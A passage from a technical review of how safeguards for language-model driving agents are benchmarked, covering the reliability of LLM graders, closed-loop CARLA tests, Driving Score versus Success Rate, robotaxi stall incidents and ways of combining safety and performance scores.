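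DashBench also shows that a small spread across repeated gradings can be weak evidence that a score is reliable. Grading the same replies five times gave standard deviations of at most 0.70 percentage points. But the smallest InternVL3.5 model averages 10.84% in those five runs and 8.64% in the main results, a gap of more than nine times that model's standard deviation. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which could come from a different set of replies or a change in the grading software.

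*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing safety verdicts. Human annotators decided whether recorded driving was reasonable in its context, and the study tested how well different methods reproduced those decisions on 1,083 two-second clips. The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so guessing gives 50%. EPDMS, the extended version of NAVSIM's score, uses fixed rules and no language model.

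| Method | AUC, % | Accuracy with a pass mark of 0.7, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.59 | 76.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.61 | 65.73 |
| EPDMS | 57.67 | 66.94 |
| DriveJudge, larger version | 78.90 | 80.89 |

Approving every clip would be as accurate as GPT-5.4 was, because 76.7% of the clips show reasonable driving. GPT-5.4's AUC shows that the model could not tell good driving from bad.

DriveJudge uses a language model to decide which rules matter in a scene, and ordinary programs then measure collisions and lane departures. Training also helped, and a smaller version reached an AUC of 68.67% with training alone and 77.95% with training and rules. Sun and colleagues conclude that language models lack the spatial precision to judge fine details of safety by themselves.

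This is strong evidence against assuming that a general-purpose model can replace a geometric check, but it doesn't give an error rate for GPT-4o's verdicts in the GuardAD tests. The annotators judged whether driving was reasonable, not whether another action would have caused a crash, and the researchers selected segments where human drivers scored poorly on fixed rules. A model grader might do better on more obvious dangers.

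### Turning answers into simulated driving

Running the agent's decisions in a simulator avoids the need for a verdict. *BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a closed-loop test for agents that answer in words. The agent receives images from the CARLA simulator and writes a command such as "keep going straight". A second language model converts the command into steering, throttle and brake values, either by generating numbers or by choosing from a fixed list. The car then moves, and the agent receives the next images.

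The benchmark has 220 standard routes and 220 threat routes. To create the threat routes, the system prompts the agent to describe what is happening in a scene, what might influence the next few moments and what the car should do. Another model combines the responses into a description of a dangerous situation, which a scenario generator builds. The benchmark's Success Rate is the share of routes completed without a violation.

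GuardAD raised DriveLM's Success Rate from 8.46% to 12.32%, an increase of 3.86 percentage points. The 45.60% improvement that Zhang and colleagues report is relative to the starting rate. Even with GuardAD, the car failed on almost 88% of routes. The starting rate matches DriveLM's earlier result on the threat routes, so the test probably used those. On 220 routes, the gain amounts to eight or nine more successes.

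Treating the two conditions as independent samples of 220 routes gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −2 to +10 percentage points. Comparing them route by route could be more precise. If nine routes improved and none got worse, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If 15 improved and six got worse, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.08. Zhang and colleagues report only the totals, which fit either case.

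Changing how the agent's words become controls can have a similar effect. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues let DriveLM add a speed to its commands, its Success Rate on the standard routes rose from 9.09% to 12.52% without any safeguard. This doesn't invalidate GuardAD's gain, but it suggests that imprecise commands may limit the agent as much as dangerous decisions do.

The closed-loop result is still useful evidence for GuardAD, because a car can't complete a route by standing still. But a route can fail for reasons other than a collision, and the paper gives no closed-loop collision rate. The result therefore can't confirm that GuardAD lowers the collision rate by anything close to 28.52 percentage points.

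The earlier benchmark can also show whether agents with fewer judged accidents drive better. The table lists the agents from lowest to highest accident rate without a safeguard, as judged by GPT-4o. LLaMA and LLaVA are the models that convert commands into controls. The last row comes from a lane-following test with Jetbot, a small robot car. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | EM-VLM4AD | DriveLM | Dolphins |
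|---|---|---|---|
| Judged accident rate | 53.92 | 64.13 | 89.33 |
| Success on threat routes, LLaMA with fixed list | 9.50 | 8.46 | 7.70 |
| Success on threat routes, LLaMA with generated numbers | 7.61 | 7.91 | 7.91 |
| Success on threat routes, LLaVA with fixed list | 4.96 | 4.35 | 1.99 |
| Success on threat routes, LLaVA with generated numbers | 4.55 | 6.00 | 7.12 |
| Lane following with Jetbot | 60 | 46 | 34 |

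If the verdicts predicted driving, success would fall from left to right. It does with both fixed lists and with Jetbot, but it rises when LLaVA generates the numbers. Chance alone would put three agents in the expected order one time in six. Even where the order matches, success on the threat routes differs by 3 percentage points or less, while the judged accident rates differ by 35. The verdicts may contain some information about driving, but these results don't support using them to measure how much the agents' driving differs.

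### The laboratory-vehicle test

Zhang and colleagues used no grading model in their laboratory study. They counted a collision when no stop command came in time. Over 20 trials, DriveLM's collision rate was 65% alone and 40% with GuardAD. The agent only processed recordings of a person driving, so its decisions never moved a vehicle.

An agent that always stops would score perfectly under this rule. The study had no matching trials without a pedestrian, so it couldn't detect unnecessary stops. The rule also accepts a stop from either DriveLM or GuardAD. If DriveLM gives the same answers with and without GuardAD, GuardAD can lower the collision count but not raise it.

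The sample is small as well. Both systems saw the same recordings, so the appropriate comparison counts the recordings on which their results differ. To go from 13 collisions to 8, at least five must differ. If exactly five do, all in GuardAD's favour, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625,

just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. With six changes in GuardAD's favour and one against, it would be 0.125. This calculation assumes that changes could go either way, which the scoring rule may not allow.

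### Checking verdicts against collisions

To validate a judged accident rate, a tester needs both a verdict and a simulated outcome for each case. The tester could start a dangerous scene at a fixed moment, collect the agent's reply and ask the grading model for a verdict. The simulator would then carry out the same reply and record whether the car hit anything.

Two error rates would connect the verdicts to the outcomes. Let s be the share of real collisions that the grader identifies and f the share of safe cases that it wrongly calls accidents. If C is the true collision rate, the judged rate J is

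J = sC + f(1 − C), so C = (J − f) / (s − f).

Suppose GPT flags 90% of real collisions (s) and 30% of cases without one (f), and that these rates are the same with and without GuardAD. DriveLM's GPT-judged collision rates of 64.13% without GuardAD and 35.61% with it would then correspond to true rates of about 57% and 9%. The true reduction would be about 48 percentage points, compared with a judged reduction of about 29.

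But the added text might change how the grader behaves. If cautious wording made it more lenient, s might fall to 60% and f to 10% when GuardAD is active. The true collision rate with GuardAD would then be 51%, and the real reduction would be only 6 percentage points. The published verdicts fit both possibilities, so a tester has to measure the grader's errors separately with and without the safeguard.

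*Jev with Foresight* (2026) reports miss and false-alarm rates for a model that predicts how traffic will move, not for one that grades answers. In replayed real traffic, the model missed 7.9% of dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 9.8% of safe ones. Assuming instead that other vehicles keep a constant velocity gave a miss rate of 8.5% and a false-alarm rate of 15.5%.

Even errors this small matter when collisions are rare. If 1% of actions led to a collision, a grader with that model's two error rates would report an accident rate of 10.6%. A grader that works well on accident videos could therefore greatly overstate the danger of ordinary driving, so validation also needs many safe cases.

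Koran and colleagues offer labelled collisions from CARLA and a separate benchmark of real dashcam videos, Real-Collide. Both could help test whether a grader recognizes a collision. But neither shows whether a different action would have prevented the collision, so the tester still has to rerun scenes with the agent's choice.

If a grader identifies 90% of collisions, a manageable sample of about 140 collisions is enough to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Each condition needs its own 140 collisions, so more scenes are needed when a safeguard makes collisions rarer. A vague reply such as "decelerate" would also need to be simulated at several braking strengths.

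## How the choice of score and scenes changes the result

Counting collisions in a simulator removes the doubt about whether a grading model's grades are right, but the tester still has to choose a score and a set of scenes. Those two choices determine whether the rule-based guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues appears to improve driving or harm it.

### When a crash scores higher than a stop

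Suppose two agents meet the cyclist halfway along a route. One hits the cyclist and drives on to the end. The other stops in time but never sets off again, and the simulator eventually ends the route. If the cyclist counts as a vehicle, version 2.0 of CARLA's formula gives these Driving Scores:

Crash, then finish: 100 × 0.60 = 60

Stop halfway: 50 × 1 = 50

Version 2.1 gives 58.8 to an agent that hits a vehicle and finishes the route, and 50 to one that stops halfway without an infraction, so the agent that crashed scores higher under either version. The agent that stops would have to cover about 60% of the route to outscore it. If the agent that stops halfway also exceeds the scenario's time limit while waiting, its score falls to about 35. An agent that hits a pedestrian and finishes scores 50, the same as one that stops halfway without an infraction.

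Success Rate gives both agents zero. On Fail2Drive, the benchmark that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues used, collisions, timeouts and blockages all fail a route, while driving too slowly and leaving the route's lanes do not (*AutoAgent0*, 2026). *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that Success Rate on another benchmark also does not depend on how severe a failure is.

On long routes, Driving Score can favour stopping partway over finishing. CARLA revised the formula in version 2.1 because of this problem, but the change only reduced it. If a car would hit two vehicles in the second half of a route, it scores 42 for finishing and 50 for stopping halfway. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, described the problem on CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.39 kilometres and contain around 100 hazards each. Fail2Drive's routes are much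 shorter and centre on one hazard, so a crash is more likely to score higher than a stop.

### The guard's results on familiar and unfamiliar scenes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides 100 pairs of routes, with the same location and traffic within each pair. One route has a standard CARLA hazard of the kind agents meet in training, and the other has an altered version of it, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran each route three times with their guard, which can only slow the car or limit its steering.

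| Scenes | Score | Without guard | With guard | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Driving Score | 90.2 | 86.7 | −3.5 |
| Familiar | Success Rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | −1.0 |
| Familiar | Harmonic mean | 91.7 | 89.4 | −2.3 |
| Unfamiliar | Driving Score | 79.5 | 80.0 | +0.5 |
| Unfamiliar | Success Rate | 70.7% | 81.3% | +10.6 |
| Unfamiliar | Harmonic mean | 74.8 | 80.6 | +5.8 |

On unfamiliar scenes, the Success Rate rose by 10.6 percentage points, which is the 15% relative improvement reported in the paper's abstract. The Driving Score rose by only 0.6% in relative terms. In 300 runs, the guard led to about 32 more successes on unfamiliar scenes and three fewer on familiar ones. The loss of three could easily be chance. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the gain on unfamiliar scenes would be about 4 to 17 percentage points.

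That interval doesn't account for possible differences in software, hardware or simulated traffic between the two sets of runs, which could have shifted the scores even though both used the same trained network. The figures without the guard come from Fail2Drive's public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves. Running the unguarded network again on the machines used for the guarded version would remove this doubt.

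Patiño Idarraga and colleagues say the two scores contrast because Driving Score penalizes both collisions and stalled routes, so trading one for the other barely changes it. Their results suggest that slow driving matters too. Successful routes have no disqualifying infractions, so if Driving Score ignored slow driving and lane departures, as Success Rate does, every successful route would score 100 and the average could not fall below the Success Rate. But with the guard, the average Driving Score is 80.0 and the Success Rate is 81.3%. Slow driving is more likely than lane departures to explain the gap, because the guard made slow driving much more common.

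If failed routes averaged 50 points with and without the guard, 10.6 percentage points more successes should have raised the Driving Score by roughly 5.3 points. It rose by 0.5, so the score could be hiding a loss of about 4.8 points.

Bench2Drive, an older set of 220 short CARLA routes, leaves slow driving out of its Driving Score. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), it compares the car's speed with nearby traffic at 20 points along the route and reports the result separately, as Efficiency. Gerstenecker and colleagues state that Fail2Drive follows Bench2Drive's protocol, but their results don't fit that, because one agent, TCP, has a Driving Score of 24.7 on familiar scenes, lower than its Success Rate of 39.1%.

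Changing the scoring protocol can change a model's score more than adding a safeguard does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that Hydra-NeXt gets a Driving Score of 65.89 when slow driving is penalized and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's protocol, which doesn't penalize slow driving and allows more time.

Neither Success Rate nor Driving Score is a neutral measure of whether the guard is worth having. Success Rate includes the guard's safety gain but leaves out its most common drawback. Driving Score includes both, and the drawback nearly cancels the gain.

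A system can improve on both scores, however. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) adds a runtime system to existing driving models. With the planner BridgeDrive, it raised the Driving Score on unfamiliar scenes from 81.9 to 88.9 and the Success Rate from 75% to 94%. On familiar scenes, the Driving Score stayed at 91.6 and the Success Rate rose from 95% to 99%. The figures for BridgeDrive alone on unfamiliar scenes match its leaderboard entry, so this comparison may have the same weakness as the guard's. Still, the results suggest that part of the guard's trade-off comes from the guard itself.

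### Whether a stop and a crash are different kinds of outcome

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues regard the flat Driving Score as a fault in the metric, because a car can score higher by driving on and crashing later than by waiting for a chance to pass that never comes. They propose that benchmarks for rare hazards treat a cautious stop and a collision as different categories of outcome, not as infractions with different weights. A stopped car can usually try again or get help, while a collision may injure someone permanently.

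Their own main measure, the harmonic mean of Driving Score and Success Rate, doesn't separate stops from crashes because neither component does.

Luo and colleagues' closed-loop tests show what separate categories would reveal and why a strict ranking is difficult. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle in each of the 163 scenes. The "neither" category covers stalled cars and runs that ended for any other reason.

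| Driver | Passed safely | Hit the pedestrian | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, before extra training | 59.5% | 35.6% | 4.9% |
| ReCogDrive, after open-loop training | 42.9% | 9.8% | 47.3% |
| LAW, before extra training | 0% | 0% | 100% |

AutoVLA ranks first by share of safe passages, although it hits the pedestrian in more than a third of the scenes. If one collision counted as worse than any number of stalls, LAW, which hardly moves, would rank first.

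Suppose a safe passage is worth 1, a collision −c and anything else 0. ReCogDrive beats AutoVLA if

0.429 − 0.098c > 0.595 − 0.356c,

which means c > 0.64. Once c exceeds 4.4, ReCogDrive's total is negative and LAW beats it by doing nothing. Most people would say that hitting a pedestrian is far worse than 4.4 safe passages are good. They would still not want a car that never moves, because on most streets no pedestrian is about to step out. A separate category for collisions therefore needs a minimum standard for progress, and that standard has to come from scenes without an emergency.

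The other reply to Patiño Idarraga and colleagues is that stopped cars burden other people and can be dangerous. Recent robotaxi incidents support this, though the reports concern robotaxis in general, not language-model drivers.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101. It stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it, but after 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

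Nothing touched the Waymo car, so a measure that counted only the car's own collisions would have missed the crash. CARLA would not have ended the route for inactivity either, because its limit is 180 seconds and the crash came after 138 seconds.

Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* reports that on 1 March 2026 a Waymo car stopped across a road and blocked emergency responders on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it. The report does not establish that the delay changed anyone's outcome. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a malfunction in Wuhan stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. A benchmark that tests one car at a time can't measure what happens when many cars stop at once.

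Sudden braking can injure people in the car. Engadget cites an analysis of US workplace-safety records that found test drivers at Waymo and Zoox suffered dozens of injuries in 2025, including sprains and whiplash. Sudden braking was the most common cause. A collision rate would not count these injuries if the car hit nothing.

Staying put is also not always safer. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo car, which braked hard but ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Moving can cause harm too. In San Francisco in 2023, a car from the company Cruise stopped after another vehicle threw a woman into its path, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

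Regulators now treat stalled cars as a safety problem. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reports that in July 2026 the US road-safety regulator identified a pattern of autonomous cars getting in responders' way and demanded that manufacturers fix it. Texas had already responded to similar incidents by requiring licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, argue that robotaxis almost always respond to trouble by stopping, waiting and contacting support, and that crash rates don't measure the harm this can do.

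These cases don't show that stopping is as bad as crashing. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, relying on Waymo's own crash reports. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and half of those happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver should stop. Waymo's cars made few mistakes, and these mostly involved excessive caution. The company estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

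The cases show that the effect of a stop depends on where it happens and how long it lasts. A 20-second wait behind a parked van is a small delay, but stopping beside a freeway ramp for two minutes is a hazard. A benchmark could record the location and duration of each stop and also count crashes between other vehicles nearby.

### Which scenes the test contains

The guard gains on unfamiliar scenes and loses on familiar ones, so its overall effect depends on how many of each the test contains. Let q be the share of unfamiliar scenes, G the gain on them and L the loss on familiar ones. The average change is

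qG − (1 − q)L,

and the guard breaks even when q = L / (L + G).

The guard raises Success Rate by 10.6 percentage points in unfamiliar scenes (G) and lowers it by 1.0 in familiar ones (L), so it breaks even when 1.0 / 11.6, or about 9%, of scenes are unfamiliar. For Driving Score, G is 0.5 points and L is 3.5, so the break-even share is 3.5 / 4.0, or about 88%. Between these two shares, the guard improves Success Rate but worsens Driving Score. The benchmark falls in this range because half its scenes are unfamiliar, and across all of them the guard raises Success Rate by 4.8 percentage points and lowers Driving Score by 1.5 points.

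Small measurement errors would change both thresholds a lot. The 9% figure is based on a loss of three runs out of 300. If the true loss were 3 percentage points instead of 1, the guard would break even at 22%. If its gain of 0.5 in Driving Score were a loss of 0.5, it would not break even on that score with any mix of scenes.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also ran the guard on Bench2Drive, whose hazards the agent knows well. The Driving Score fell from 94.5 to 89 and the Success Rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. If these losses replace those from Fail2Drive's familiar scenes, the thresholds become about 28% by Success Rate and 92% by Driving Score. The two scores still disagree over most mixes, but Success Rate favors the guard over fewer mixes than it did with the 9% threshold.

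These thresholds also cannot be compared directly with the share of unusual situations on real roads, because Fail2Drive's familiar routes contain hazards too, and neither half of the benchmark represents an uneventful drive. On an empty road, the guard's loss may be close to zero if it rarely intervenes, but the loss could add up over many miles if its speed and distance margins constantly slow the car.

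In some of the unfamiliar scenes, the car should ignore something harmless, such as a traffic cone in the next lane or pedestrians standing safely on the pavement. In others, obstacles block both lanes and the car should stop and wait. A guard that brakes too readily would probably do badly on the harmless objects and well on the blocked roads, so changing the mix of scenes could reverse the result. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report one average for all unfamiliar scenes, so readers can't tell how often the guard braked for cones.

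A test made only of accidents, such as *VRU-Accident*, gives safe scenes no weight, so unnecessary interventions can't appear in the result, however common they would be in traffic. This matters most for the forced-stop version of GuardAD, which Zhang and colleagues tested only on such scenes.

Adding matched control scenes, like those of Luo and colleagues, is a fairly easy remedy. For example, a version of *VRU-Accident* could include clips from the same roads that end without incident.

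Whether the scenes respond to the car can change the result just as much. Luo and colleagues gave AutoVLA extra training on fixed scenes, which made its open-loop plans much safer. But when the trained model drove in closed loop, it hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of scenes, up from 35.6% before the training. A tester with only the open-loop figures would have reported a large safety gain, even though closed-loop collisions had more than doubled. Further training in closed loop cut collisions to 12.3% and raised safe passages to 78.5%.

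### Combining or jointly reporting two scores

A tester who has both an accident rate and a performance score can compare safeguards in several ways. The three versions of DriveLM on the accident videos make a good test case because the safest version has the worst answers. According to GPT-4o, forced stop has a judged accident rate of 28.74% and an answer score of 38.16 (assumed to be out of 100), while action revision has 35.61% and 52.21. Without a safeguard, DriveLM has 64.13% and 42.42.

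The table applies three methods to the grades from GPT-4o and Qwen-3. The first two define safety as 100 − A. The third excludes any version with more than 35% judged accidents and takes the highest answer score among the rest.

| Method | Judge | No safeguard | Forced stop | Action revision | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | GPT-4o | 39.1 | 54.7 | 58.3 | Action revision |
| Equal weights | Qwen-3 | 18.4 | 42.2 | 54.8 | Action revision |
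| Harmonic mean | GPT-4o | 38.9 | 49.7 | 57.7 | Action revision |
| Harmonic mean | Qwen-3 | 18.3 | 24.1 | 52.0 | Action revision |
| At most 35% accidents | GPT-4o | Excluded | 38.16 | Excluded | Forced stop |
| At most 35% accidents | Qwen-3 | Excluded | 14.56 | 42.36 | Action revision |

**A weighted score.** The general form is

w(100 − A) + (1 − w)S,

where w is the weight on safety. With GPT-4o's grades, forced stop overtakes action revision when w exceeds 0.67, which means that avoiding one judged accident per 100 cases is worth at least 2.05 points of answer score. With Qwen-3's grades, w has to exceed 0.91, or 10.6 points per accident.

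Stating the weight makes the value judgement visible, but the judgement is still hard to defend. An answer-score point is not a unit of harm or of useful driving, so nobody can say how many points a prevented accident should be worth. Equal weights are not neutral, because they make a prevented accident worth exactly one point. Driving Score's penalty factors also weigh each collision against route distance, which a reader who sees only the total may not notice.

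**The harmonic mean.** This method punishes a large gap between the two scores, so forced stop does worse than it does with equal weights. It looks as if it avoids choosing a price, but its price changes with the scores. Near any given result, one point of S is worth

((100 − A) / S)²

points of safety. With GPT-4o's grades, that is 1.5 for action revision and 3.5 for forced stop. An accident prevented therefore counts for less in a version whose answers are poor, which is a strange rule for someone standing in the road.

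The harmonic mean would be even less suitable for ordinary driving, where accidents are rare. Suppose an agent has an answer score of 50 and a safeguard cuts its accident rate from 1% to 0.1%. The harmonic mean rises from 66.4 to 66.6. Raising the answer score by one point instead would increase it to 67.3, so a slightly better-written answer would count for more than preventing nine out of ten accidents.

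A tester can set the highest acceptable accident rate and choose the best performer below it. This is closest to what Patiño Idarraga and colleagues want, because better answers cannot make up for exceeding the limit. The choice of limit is an explicit value judgement. With GPT-4o's grades, the best performer is action revision at a limit of 40% and forced stop at 35%, while no version meets a limit of 25%.

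The drawback is the sharp cutoff. Action revision misses the 35% limit by 0.61 percentage points, less than the standard error of 1.5 points from the choice of videos, and it would pass under Qwen-3's verdicts. The method also ignores improvement below the limit, so a version with a 34% accident rate and slightly better answers would rank above one with a 5% rate. There is also no obvious limit to choose for a set of accident videos, whereas on real roads a regulator could start from the human crash rate.

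A limit also works only if it applies to the right quantity. Luo and colleagues used the method in reverse when choosing between versions of an open-loop model. They set limits on unnecessary braking and other faults, then chose the version with the fewest collisions. The ReCogDrive model that they trained without control scenes stayed well below their limit of 0.10 on the unnecessary braking rate in the final test scenes, although it had lost most of its progress when no pedestrian appeared. For closed-loop training, they required at least 90% of the starting model's progress in the control scenes, and a similar rule would have excluded this ReCogDrive model.

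The tester can also plot each version as a point, with accident rate on one axis and performance on the other. For DriveLM, action revision is better than no safeguard on both axes, according to both judges, so that conclusion doesn't depend on how the two scores are weighted. Forced stop and action revision are each better on one axis, so to choose between them the reader has to decide how much performance to give up for fewer accidents.

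A plot becomes more useful if the tester varies how strict a safeguard is. The tester could raise or lower the certainty GuardAD requires before enforcing a constraint, or change the braking strength assumed in the guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues. Each setting would add a point, and the points would form a curve. A safeguard whose curve lay above another's everywhere would be better no matter how heavily the reader weighs accidents. Comparing single points can mislead because one safeguard may be set more strictly than the other.

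The published versions of GuardAD differ in design, not strictness, so they don't form such a curve. A simple benchmark for one is to use forced stop for a random half of the violations and action revision for the rest, which should give about 32.2% judged accidents and an answer score of 45.2, according to GPT-4o. A strictness setting is worth having only if it does better than this kind of random mixture.

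Plotting accidents against performance shows the trade-off between them, but the result still depends on the scenes tested, which in these versions of DriveLM are all accidents. For a forced stop, the most informative second axis would be the rate of unnecessary interventions in ordinary traffic, which nobody has measured for GuardAD.
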